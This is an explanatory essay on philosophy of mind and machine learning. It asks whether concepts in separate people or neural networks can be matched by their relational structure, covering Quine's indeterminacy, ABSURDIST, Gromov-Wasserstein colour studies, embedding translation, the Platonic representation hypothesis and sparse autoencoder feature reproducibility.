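Lewis's proposal rules out the wild alternatives but not the close ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it to favour rabbits over undetached rabbit parts, but Lewis wrote in a footnote that rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. It is also not obvious that having three sides is more natural than having three corners, so the proposal gives little help with K7 and M2.

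Davidson replied that the remaining indeterminacy is harmless, like the choice of a temperature scale. A room at 20 °C is also at 68 °F, and it still has a real temperature. Quine thought indeterminacy showed that there are no facts about which translation is correct, while Davidson thought it showed only that the facts about meaning can be stated in several ways. His comparison fits the swapped boxes well, because a rule converts one scheme into the other and the truth conditions stay the same. It fits the emeralds less well. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes an accurate thermometer inaccurate, but switching interpretations means that a speaker who was right about emeralds is now wrong.

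### Indeterminate thought logs

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, argues that the indeterminacy of interpretation threatens Chalmers's propositional interpretability. If an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, and several incompatible sets satisfy all the constraints equally well, then thought logging has no unique sequence of beliefs and goals to recover, and the log depends on choices the engineer made beforehand. This matters for safety because whether a system is trustworthy seems to depend on what it believes and wants. The abstract suggests either rejecting the view that interpretation fixes an agent's attitudes or defending constraints strict enough to leave only one set.

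How serious this is depends on how the rival logs differ. A log based on the swapped boxes would be absurd to read, but it would have the same truth conditions and lead to the same predictions. Rival logs that attributed different goals would be a much worse problem. Suppose Ada opens box 2. She may want a triangle and believe that box 2 holds one, or she may want a square and believe, wrongly, that box 2 holds one. Either combination of goal and belief explains what she did. But an engineer who can see inside her network finds that she opened the box after counting three sides, and can change the count to see whether she still opens it. Anyone who says she wants a square then has to explain why counting three sides made her believe the box held one. The objection is therefore strong against logs based on behaviour alone, but extending it to logs based on all the computational facts would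 require an example in which those facts are compatible with more than one set of goals, and Lewis doubted that anyone could produce one.

Rejecting interpretivism wouldn't guarantee a unique log either, since theories based on information also leave it open whether K7 means "three-sided" or "three-cornered".

### Relative to a mapping and a purpose

If Quine is right, "K7 and M2 have the same content" is incomplete without a scheme of translation, just as "It is 20 degrees" is incomplete without a scale. Not every scheme is acceptable. If a scheme paired K7 with M9, Ben's label for octagons, and changed nothing else, Ben would fetch an octagon when Ada wanted a triangle.

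Several schemes may still be equally good. Lewis suggests that we can then credit Karl either with only the attitudes that all the tied schemes assign him, or with every attitude that at least one of them assigns him. We can extend this to two agents. On the strict standard, K7 and M2 match only if every acceptable scheme pairs them, and on the lenient standard they match if at least one does.

Whether a translation scheme is acceptable depends partly on its purpose. Quine never denied that translation is possible in practice, and he thought we have good practical reasons to choose "rabbit", because it makes conversation easier. If Ada and Ben only need to fetch cards for each other, pairing K7 with M2 works. But suppose an engineer wants to predict what each will store when a flap hides one corner of a triangle. Ada can still see part of all three sides, so she stores K7. Ben sees only two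 corners, so he doesn't store M2. The engineer therefore needs a scheme that distinguishes sides from corners.

One objection to this view is that an engineer's purposes should not affect whether Ada and Ben agree. If Ada is right about box 2 and Ben contradicts her, he is wrong, whatever anyone wants to predict. A defender can accept this for whole thoughts, as long as every acceptable scheme gives Ada's thought the same truth conditions as Ben's. But then agreement depends on the truth conditions the schemes share, and the choice of scheme matters only for finer distinctions, such as whether K7 means "three-sided" or "three-cornered".

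## Can relations alone show which concept matches which?

Laakso and Cottrell knew which colour sample had produced each activity pattern. Suppose we don't know which figures cause which label. We have only a shuffled list of Ada's labels, a shuffled list of Ben's, and a table of the distances between the labels in each list. Can we still pair K7 with M2?

There are only 6 ways to pair three labels with three others, so we could try them all. With 15 labels on each side, there are about 1.3 trillion. Researchers therefore use programs that improve a guess step by step. They then score the result against the true pairing, which they know but don't give to the program.

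### ABSURDIST

Goldstone and Rogosky based their reply to Fodor on a small network called ABSURDIST (Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation). It has one unit for every possible pair of concepts, so three labels against three need nine units. A unit's activation lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the program favours that pair. All units start near 0.5, with small random differences. The program then repeats these steps 4,000 times:

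1. To find the support for pairing q with x, it takes every other concept r in q's system and y in x's system, and compares the distance from q to r with the distance from x to y. Two distances E and F have the similarity S = e^(−|E − F|), which is 1 if they are equal and falls quickly as they diverge. The program multiplies each similarity by the current activation of the unit that pairs r with y, adds up the results, and divides by one less than the number of concepts in the smaller system.
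2. To find the competition, it averages the activations of the rival units, which pair q with something other than x, or x with something other than q.
3. It computes N = 0.4 × support − 0.6 × competition. If N is positive, the activation C rises by N(1 − C). If N is negative, C changes by N × C, so it falls.

At the end, the program accepts every pair whose activation is above 0.55.

We can follow this for Ada's labels for triangles, squares and octagons, which are 1, 4 and 5 apart, and Ben's, which have the same distances. Let every unit start at exactly 0.5. K7 is 1 and 5 away from Ada's other labels, and M2 is 1 and 5 away from Ben's, so the support for pairing them is

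(1 + 1 + 2e^(−4)) × 0.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.51.

Pairing K7 with M6, Ben's label for squares, gets 0.36, because M6 is 1 and 4 away from the others. The competition is 0.5 in both cases, so N is about −0.10 for K7 and M2 and −0.16 for K7 and M6. Both activations fall at first, but the wrong pair's falls faster, which weakens the competition against the right pair. After four rounds the activation for K7 and M2 starts to rise, and ends close to 1.

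Goldstone and Rogosky tested ABSURDIST by representing one system's concepts as random points in a square. They made the second system by copying these points and shifting each one slightly, to imitate the differences between two people's concepts. With shifts of 0.3%, the program recovered all the pairs in fewer than half of 1,000 runs when there were three concepts, in 74% when there were five, and in 92% when there were 15. A random guess would get all 15 pairs right less than once in a trillion tries. Each concept in a larger system has more distances that set it apart from the rest, so the many connections that seemed to make holism hopeless make matching easier.

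ABSURDIST can also distinguish two concepts that have the same list of distances. In one five-concept example, two concepts are each 187, 278, 333 and 400 units from the other four. The program always told them apart, because the concept 187 units from one has different neighbours from the concept 187 units from the other. It can also match systems that share only some of their concepts. If Joan and John share the concepts of a mushroom, a fungus and a spore, but only Joan knows about truffles and only John knows about morels, the program can pair the three shared concepts and leave the others unmatched.

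These simulations show that relations can be enough, but their conditions strongly favour the method. A shift of 0.3% is about 3 units in 1,000, and people's concepts surely differ by more than that. With 0.6% noise, the program found every pair in only 17% of runs with 15 concepts. With three concepts it did so in 23% of runs, when guessing would succeed in 17%. Part of the problem is probably the formula for S, which gives two distances a similarity of only about 0.05 when they differ by 3 units. The second system was also always a copy of the first, so a correct matching always existed.

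### What one known pair adds

Suppose someone sees Ada store K7 and Ben store M2 while both are looking at the same triangle. This gives us one pair from outside the two systems. Goldstone and Rogosky simulated such a hint by starting one correct unit at 1 instead of 0.5. With 15 concepts and 0.6% noise, ABSURDIST got 31% of the pairs right without a hint. If the hint had fixed only its own pair, the figure would have risen to at most

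(0.31 × 14 + 1) ÷ 15 ≈ 35.6%.

The actual improvement was much larger, because each correct pair supports others. The extra benefit generally grew with the number of concepts.

Goldstone and Rogosky also gave the program outside evidence about every concept, letting it compare the points' absolute positions as well as their distances from one another. With ten concepts, relations alone worked better than absolute positions alone, and an equal mixture worked best. They conclude that connections to the world and connections between concepts reinforce each other. This is convincing as a claim about how to find a match, but the evidence that helps find a match need not be what makes two contents the same.

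*Platonic Reasoning* (2026) similarly relies on a few outside pairs. It connects a language model to a kind of non-text data without training the language model on paired examples. It uses 10 known pairs to fit a linear map between an encoder for that data and a model trained on text alone.

### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

Most recent studies use a method called Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which looks for the pairing under which the two distance tables disagree least. Let D_ij be the distance between concepts i and j in one system, and D′_kl the distance between k and l in the other. The method chooses the match Γ that minimises

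Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

where Γ_ik is the share of concept i that the match assigns to concept k, and the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. For a one-to-one pairing, this amounts to adding up the squared differences between matched distances.

For Ada's and Ben's three labels, the right pairing has a disagreement of 0. If we swap triangles with squares, we compare distances of 5 and 4 with distances of 4 and 5, so the disagreement is (5 − 4)² + (4 − 5)² = 2, counting each pair of labels once. If we swap triangles with octagons, the disagreement is (1 − 4)² + (4 − 1)² = 18. The right pairing scores only slightly better than the swap of triangles and squares, so a small error in the distances could lead the method to mix up these two shapes.

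The method can also divide a concept between several partners, for instance by assigning 70% of K7 to M2 and 30% to M6, and we can read these shares as probabilities. A search may get stuck at a match that no small change improves, so researchers start it from many random matches and keep the result with the least disagreement. They can do this without knowing any true pairs. Repeating the search is slow for large collections. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a program that learns the match through training and can then align new items in a single calculation.

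### Matching 93 colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied Gromov-Wasserstein matching to colour judgements from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had red-green colour blindness. On each trial, participants saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and rated how different they were. The 93 colours made 4,371 possible pairs, but nobody rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore combined the ratings of 128 randomly chosen people at a time to estimate one table of distances between the colours.

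They then matched the tables of two groups without telling the program which row stood for which colour. They did this 20 times for each kind of comparison, with these average results:

| Groups compared | Correct colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
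| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The relations between colours were thus enough to find the right colour, or a close candidate, when both groups were of the same kind. When a typical group was matched with a colour-blind one, the method did little better than chance. An ordinary comparison, which assumes that red corresponds to red, would have missed how badly the match fails. In the example that Kawakita and colleagues describe in detail, the correlation between a typical and a colour-blind group's tables was 0.66, which seems fairly high. The overall arrangements were similar, but reds and greens were close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the typical group.

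Typical participants answered on a scale from 0 to 7, while colour-blind participants used −4 to 4 without a zero. Both scales have eight steps, so the difference is unlikely to explain such a large failure, but giving both groups the same task would have made the comparison cleaner.

A more serious limitation is that the study compares groups. If typical people fell into several types with very different colour structures, two random groups of 128 would contain roughly the same mixture, and their combined tables could still match. The results therefore don't show that any two individuals match. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, and a University of Tokyo press release lists such comparisons as future work.

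The same team had earlier compared people with language models. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same 93 colours, giving them only the codes that computers use for colours. They also calculated distances in two standard colour systems, RGB and LAB. These are the results against the average ratings of people with typical colour vision:

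| Compared with typical participants | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Both language models in the table are long out of date, but the results still show that a high correlation with human ratings doesn't guarantee that matching by relations will succeed. LAB correlates with the human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, yet matching by relations nearly always fails for LAB and nearly always succeeds for GPT-4. A correlation can be high because two systems agree on broad categories, even if they differ on which shades are closest to each other.

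GPT-4 received no colours in this test and could have learned from text how people compare them, so its ratings don't show that it saw colours as people do. The study also used GPT-4's written ratings, not its activations. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore remained unclear whether the model's internal states had the same structure as its answers.

### Translating between text embeddings

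Experiments on text embeddings do use internal vectors. A text embedding is the vector a model computes for a passage, and passages with similar meanings usually get vectors that are close together. Two models' vectors for the same passage can be completely different, much like K7 and M2. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without paired examples. During training, the two models embed different passages, a million each from the same collection of search queries and answers.

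In vec2vec, one network translates vectors from the first model's space into the second's, by way of a shared space, and another translates them back. Further networks learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translators learn to fool them. This alone would not ensure that a passage about dogs gets the second model's vector for that passage, since a translation could scramble the passages and still produce realistic vectors. Training therefore adds three requirements:

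- A vector that goes into the shared space and returns to its own space should come back unchanged.
- So should a vector that the networks translate into the other space and back again.
- Translation should preserve the relations between vectors.

For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when the researchers removed either the last requirement or the one about translating back and forth.

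Jha and colleagues measured accuracy by translating a vector and checking whether the closest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same passage. Among five text models, it did for 82–100% of passages, depending on the pair. The scores among three of the models are less impressive because all three were derived from an earlier network, BERT, and their vectors were so alike that they scored 99–100% without translation. The pairs with different origins are the informative ones, since untranslated vectors scored zero and vec2vec still reached 82–100%. Gromov-Wasserstein matching also scored zero on these pairs, although its task was easier because the two sets of vectors it matched came from the same passages.

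The method sometimes failed. On medical records, a kind of text absent from its training, accuracy for models with different origins was between 1% and 60%. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, ranged from 72% for the best pair to zero for the worst. Training was also unreliable. When the researchers repeated it 15 times with different random starts, 14 runs reached 80% accuracy for a pair of related models, but only 3 did for an unrelated pair. They used the best of several runs for their main results. Someone with no paired examples would need another way to tell which run had worked.

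A simpler method avoids most of this instability. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and pairs the clusters by comparing the tables of similarities between their centres. After repeating this 30 times, the method uses the results to find roughly corresponding vectors, fits a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that carries one set onto the other, then refines it. Accuracy was 96–100% for the same 20 translations between text models, and the computation took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Dar had to use 30 clusters for one pair of models, and even then an occasional run ended at about 90%. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) adapts the method to translate one person's recorded brain responses to images into another's without paired responses.

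Dar's result is better evidence than vec2vec's that the relations themselves carry the information. A flexible network might find a complicated mapping between two spaces, but a rotation can't change any distances. If a rotation brings one model's vectors close to the other's, the two sets must already have had nearly the same shape. Dar's result also suggests why Gromov-Wasserstein matching failed on thousands of single vectors. Dar thinks a few stable landmarks are much easier to match, and that Gromov-Wasserstein might have worked on clusters too.

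### A colour circle

All these methods depend on irregularities in the structure. Suppose that Ada and Ben each have labels for six hues, evenly spaced around a circle in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta. The distance between two hues is the number of steps between them by the shorter route. Number the hues from 0 to 5, so that

d(i, j) = the smaller of |i − j| and 6 − |i − j|.

We can also match each of Ada's hues with the next one in Ben's circle, so that her red goes with his yellow, her yellow with his green, and so on. Red and green are two steps apart for Ada, and their partners, yellow and cyan, are two steps apart for Ben. Moving every hue by the same number of steps never changes a distance, so the two tables agree perfectly. Every pair is wrong, but the Gromov-Wasserstein disagreement is 0, as it is for the correct match.

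There are six such rotations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and six more matches that also reverse the order of the hues. So 12 of the 720 possible pairings fit perfectly, and no method that uses only these distances can choose among them. Which one ABSURDIST settled on would depend only on its random starting values. A larger system doesn't help if it has the same kind of symmetry, since a circle of 12 evenly spaced hues has 24 perfect matches. Goldstone and Rogosky's larger systems were easier to match because points scattered at random almost never have symmetries.

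If we learn from outside the relations that Ada's red matches Ben's red, two matches remain: the correct one and its mirror image, which swaps yellow with magenta and green with blue. Learning that yellow matches yellow would then rule out the mirror image, but learning that cyan matches cyan would not, because cyan is opposite red and stays in place when the others swap. Adding more colours can also break the symmetry. Adding pink, which is closest to red, rules out every rotation that moves the colours, and adding orange, between red and yellow, then rules out the mirror image.

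The 93 colours in the human studies were apparently too irregular for a rotated match to fit as well as the correct one, since typical groups matched each other's colours correctly half the time. Symmetry also can't easily explain why matching failed between typical and colour-blind groups. A rotated match would have paired the wrong colours while keeping the disagreement between the tables low. Kawakita and colleagues found consistently higher disagreement between the two kinds of group than within either, so the structures themselves differed.

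### Is a structural match enough?

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen connects the colour study with a puzzle from John Locke. Locke described two people whose colour experiences are swapped, so that tomatoes look to one as grass looks to the other. The puzzle is whether anyone could discover the difference if both say "red" when they see a tomato.

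Matching by relations could detect some swaps. Suppose that the structure of colour experience has no symmetries, and that people's ratings reflect their experiences. Someone with only red and green swapped would then produce a different table of ratings from everyone else. The best match would pair her experience of tomatoes with other people's experience of grass. But if her experiences were unlike anyone else's and still stood in the same relations to one another, her table would look normal and the method would not detect the difference.

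Kawakita and colleagues describe a structural match as one necessary condition for having the same experiences, and they mention language models themselves to show that it isn't sufficient. Allen reads them as claiming that two people with the same overall structure have identical experiences, and objects that a language model can have a matching structure without any conscious experience of colour. The objection is sound, but they already agree with it. They also conjecture that if two structures fail to match exactly, the experiences must differ. Taken literally, this implies that the typical groups also have different experiences from one another, since only about half of their colours were matched correctly. Noise in the ratings probably explains much of that mismatch, so a failed match is good evidence of a difference only if equally noisy data from similar people do match. The study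 meets this condition, because groups of the same size matched well when both contained the same kind of participant.

Sameness of content is separate from sameness of experience, but a match in relations doesn't guarantee the same content either if the same content requires the same truth conditions. The rotated match of the colour circle pairs Ada's thought that a tomato is red with Ben's thought that it is yellow, and only one of these thoughts is true.

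On that view of content, a match isn't necessary either. Suppose a friend with typical vision tells a colour-blind man that a tomato is red. He believes her, and his belief is true in exactly the same situations as hers, even though his table of colours would not match hers. Someone who identifies content with position in a structure has to deny that he now believes what she told him.

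## Do separately formed minds and models share enough structure?

Matching by relations works only if the two systems have similar relations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks converge on one statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training goal and kind of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows cast by the same world, and a network that learns enough from either would come to represent that world.

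Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also proved that a certain kind of learner would learn the same similarities between events from pictures as from text in an idealised world where every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it. They acknowledge that real observations lose information; for example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

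If the hypothesis were true, it would help the view that content is a position in a structure, because any two sufficiently capable agents would share the structure.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The main evidence came from a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Researchers give the same n items to two networks, X and Y. For each item i, they list the k items closest to it in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and count how many are on both lists. The score is the average share:

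overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Suppose we show five figures to Ada's and Ben's networks, and each network's activity places them along a line. With k = 2, we get:

| Figure | Ada's position | Ada's two nearest | Ben's position | Ben's two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 | square, pentagon | 0 | square, pentagon | 2 of 2 |
| Square | 2 | triangle, pentagon | 2 | triangle, pentagon | 2 of 2 |
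| Pentagon | 5 | square, hexagon | 8 | hexagon, square | 2 of 2 |
| Hexagon | 9 | pentagon, square | 11 | pentagon, octagon | 1 of 2 |
| Octagon | 19 | hexagon, pentagon | 15 | hexagon, pentagon | 2 of 2 |

The overlap is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.9. The distances agree much less. Hexagons and octagons are 10 apart for Ada and 4 apart for Ben, but the measure doesn't account for this difference.

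Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks also had more similar representations. They then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each caption or picture, they identified its nearest neighbours, the other items that the model represented most similarly. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with a vision model's. But the overlap reached only 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

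### How size inflates the scores

A similarity score means little until we know what unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that for many measures this baseline depends on the size of the networks, which is a serious problem for a claim about larger networks.

The first problem is that a network's width, the number of dimensions in its activity, can inflate similarity scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two complete tables of similarities, much as representational similarity analysis does. With d dimensions and n items, two unrelated networks get a CKA score that grows roughly in proportion to d/n while that ratio is small. In a space with many more dimensions than items, random points are all about equally far apart, so any two tables look alike. In the comparisons between vision and language models,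 d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which compares each item's k nearest neighbours, has a chance level of k/(n − 1) whatever the width. For the 10 nearest of 1,024 items, chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.16 is far above chance. For our five figures, chance is 2/4, or 0.5, so an overlap of 0.9 is weaker evidence of shared structure than it seems.

The other problem is that nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. A network with 12 layers and one with 24 give 288 pairs. If each unrelated pair had a 1% chance of scoring above some threshold, and the pairs were independent, the best pair would score above it about 94% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real probability is lower, but reporting the best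 score still favours deeper networks.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling:

1. They score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. They repeat this many times and find a threshold τ that at most 5% of the scores exceed.
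4. They report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

With five figures, we can try all 120 orders of Ben's list. Only six of them, including the correct one, give an overlap above 0.7, so the corrected score is (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.67. One of the other five also reaches 0.9. It pairs triangles with octagons and squares with hexagons, so we could not identify the right pairing from neighbours alone.

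### What converges after the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models using 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the plotted scores no longer rose systematically with size. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points can be moved onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A comparison of video and language models gave the same pattern.

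The Aristotelian representation hypothesis holds that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to which. It is weaker than the Platonic representation hypothesis because networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours, but networks with the same neighbours can have different geometries. The result behind it removes most of the evidence for global convergence but doesn't show that global convergence is false.

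*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and counts the links the two trees share. Ada's and Ben's trees both link triangle to square, square to pentagon, pentagon to hexagon and hexagon to octagon, so the overlap is 4 out of 4.

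On the same 204 pairs of models, both kinds of overlap were above chance for every pair after correction, and both generally rose with capability. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less credit the more its two lengths differed. If one length is r times the other after rescaling, the link counts for r^(−1/τ), where τ here is a setting for strictness and a smaller τ is stricter. The last two columns show how much of the original score remained:

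| Setting | Credit if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | almost 0 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The percentages were bound to fall, because a stricter rule always gives less credit, and the last row requires agreement to within about 1%. The first row suggests that the lengths of shared links are usually fairly similar. The more important result is that the rise with capability flattened as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and spanning trees. More capable models agree more about which items belong together, but there is much less evidence that they are converging on exact distances.

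The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. It is therefore unsurprising that the two kinds of overlap were strongly correlated across the 204 pairs (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. accept that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

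These results count against the version of the structural view that Laakso and Cottrell took from Churchland, on which two points represent the same thing if they have the same distances to other points. The representations of a picture and its caption rarely meet that standard, even in capable models. Most neighbours still differ at an overlap of 0.16, so a defender who claimed instead that content depends only on which items are neighbours would have to treat shared content as a matter of degree, with the problems that raises.

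Text models may share more structure with each other. If the distances between representations differed greatly from one text model to another, it would be hard to explain how *mini-vec2vec* translated between them with little more than a rotation. The corrected studies compared language models with models of pictures or video, which receive different information. Their language models also date from about 2022 and 2023, so the studies don't show how far the trend has continued.

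### Convergence on what?

Even full convergence wouldn't show that models had found the structure of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models come to share semantic structure but rejects the Platonic explanation that they are converging on a statistical model of reality. Such a model, meaning the probabilities with which events occur, is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that without a criterion for what fixes content, we may mistake spurious correlation for representation.

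Models could also become alike for more ordinary reasons, whether or not there is one best way to represent the world. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to make AI systems reason like people, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Such explanations matter less for whether Ada and Ben share a structure. If they share one because they had the same teacher, it is still shared, but it would include any mistakes the teacher passed on to both of them.

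### Do two runs find the same features?

Overlap between neighbours does not show whether two networks divide their activity into the same concepts. Researchers can test this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a network's activity into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activity from that list. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and contributes its own direction to the reconstruction. If these features were the network's own concepts, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should learn the same ones.

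In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting values. They then matched the autoencoders' 32,768 features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once for the directions the features respond to and once for the directions they contribute. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

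Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well when it would be active. Its closest available match responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a network's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

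Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Part of the difference from the earlier result must come from the setup, because they used fewer features, compared only the directions that features contribute, and let several features match the same feature in another autoencoder.

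Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction, and GPT-2's predictions from it, much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the resulting features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of these features could still score well. A convincing English description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a real unit of the network.

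The number of "shared concepts" also depends partly on the choice of autoencoder. With an older design, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the reconstruction captured 83% of the variation in activity instead of 89%.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that the unstable features, which rarely reappeared individually, together covered much the same part of the activity space in every run. Similarly, two maps of a town might use different grids, one running north and east, the other northeast and northwest. No line on one grid would match a line on the other, yet either grid could give the position of every house. The agent whose only labels were "grellow" and "circtangular" could likewise still represent a thing as red and square. If two agents divide the same information differently, their labels may fail to match even though they can express the same propositions.

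### What counts as the same feature?

The results above depend mostly on directions, but Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that features from two autoencoders can match exactly in direction and not at all in when they are active, or the reverse, even when both autoencoders reconstruct the network's activations perfectly. For example, each autoencoder might have one feature for red triangles and another for blue ones, with all four contributing the same direction. The first autoencoder's feature for red triangles then has a similarity of 1 with the second's feature for blue triangles, although the two are never active together. Two features can also be active on exactly the same inputs but contribute perpendicular directions.

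If a feature's content depends on what activates it, two features with matching directions can have different contents. Suvorikova and colleagues propose choosing a standard of similarity and then allowing one feature's activity to be divided among several partners. If a second autoencoder splits "triangle" into "red triangle" and "blue triangle", the method can assign the general feature partly to each. This describes the relation between the two sets of features better than forcing a choice of one partner, but it gives up the idea that each label has a single counterpart.

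A third standard is a feature's effect on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies such a test to matched features in DINOv2, a vision model, and finds that the share of pairs passing rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Features shared across models

Separate models are harder to compare because their activity lies in different spaces, so directions in one can't be compared with directions in another. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) report that matching features from separately trained autoencoders by when they are active pairs only a minority of them. They instead trained one set of features for four language models from different families, each with about a billion weights. Each model has its own mapping into and out of the shared set. During training, features chosen for one model must also help reconstruct the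 activity of the others.

This shared set of features captured 96.6% as much of the variation as separate autoencoders did. When features were selected separately for each model, the strengths of the same feature in different models were more closely correlated than those of features that researchers had matched after separate training. Across the study, these correlations were 1.8 times as high. Descriptions of features in one model also applied to the same features in another.

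The comparison is not quite a fair test of natural agreement, since training pushed the shared features to agree. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared set of features can be learned for these models. This is still informative, because if the four models stored quite different information, features forced to serve all of them should have reconstructed each one badly. The shared features lost very little.

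*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports something similar after translating several language models' activity into a common space. On the same text, a single autoencoder selected 32 features for each model, and about 24 of them were the same for any two models. It did equally well for OLMo, a model it wasn't trained on, although OLMo's activity also had to be translated first. One feature responded to numbers such as "three" and another to nationalities. Such experiments show that we can build a good common vocabulary for models, but not that the models already shared one.

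### How far people share a concept

We shouldn't expect two models to match more closely than two people who use the same word. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans to make comparisons, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person made 36 comparisons for one animal or politician, then repeated them all. People gave the same answer 88% of the time. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical model that allowed for this inconsistency and was biased toward fewer groups.

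The results suggest that common concepts each have at least 10 to 30 variants in the population. The chance that two random people were in the same group was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged features such as whether a seal is graceful, found similar numbers of groups. But participants generally thought about two-thirds of people would agree with their answer, even when hardly anyone did.

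Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for individual words. These figures are hard to interpret because a simple rate of matching answers can't be as low as 33% when people choose between two options. If 60% of people choose the whale and 40% the penguin, two random people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and an even split still gives 0.5. The grouping results are therefore safer evidence.

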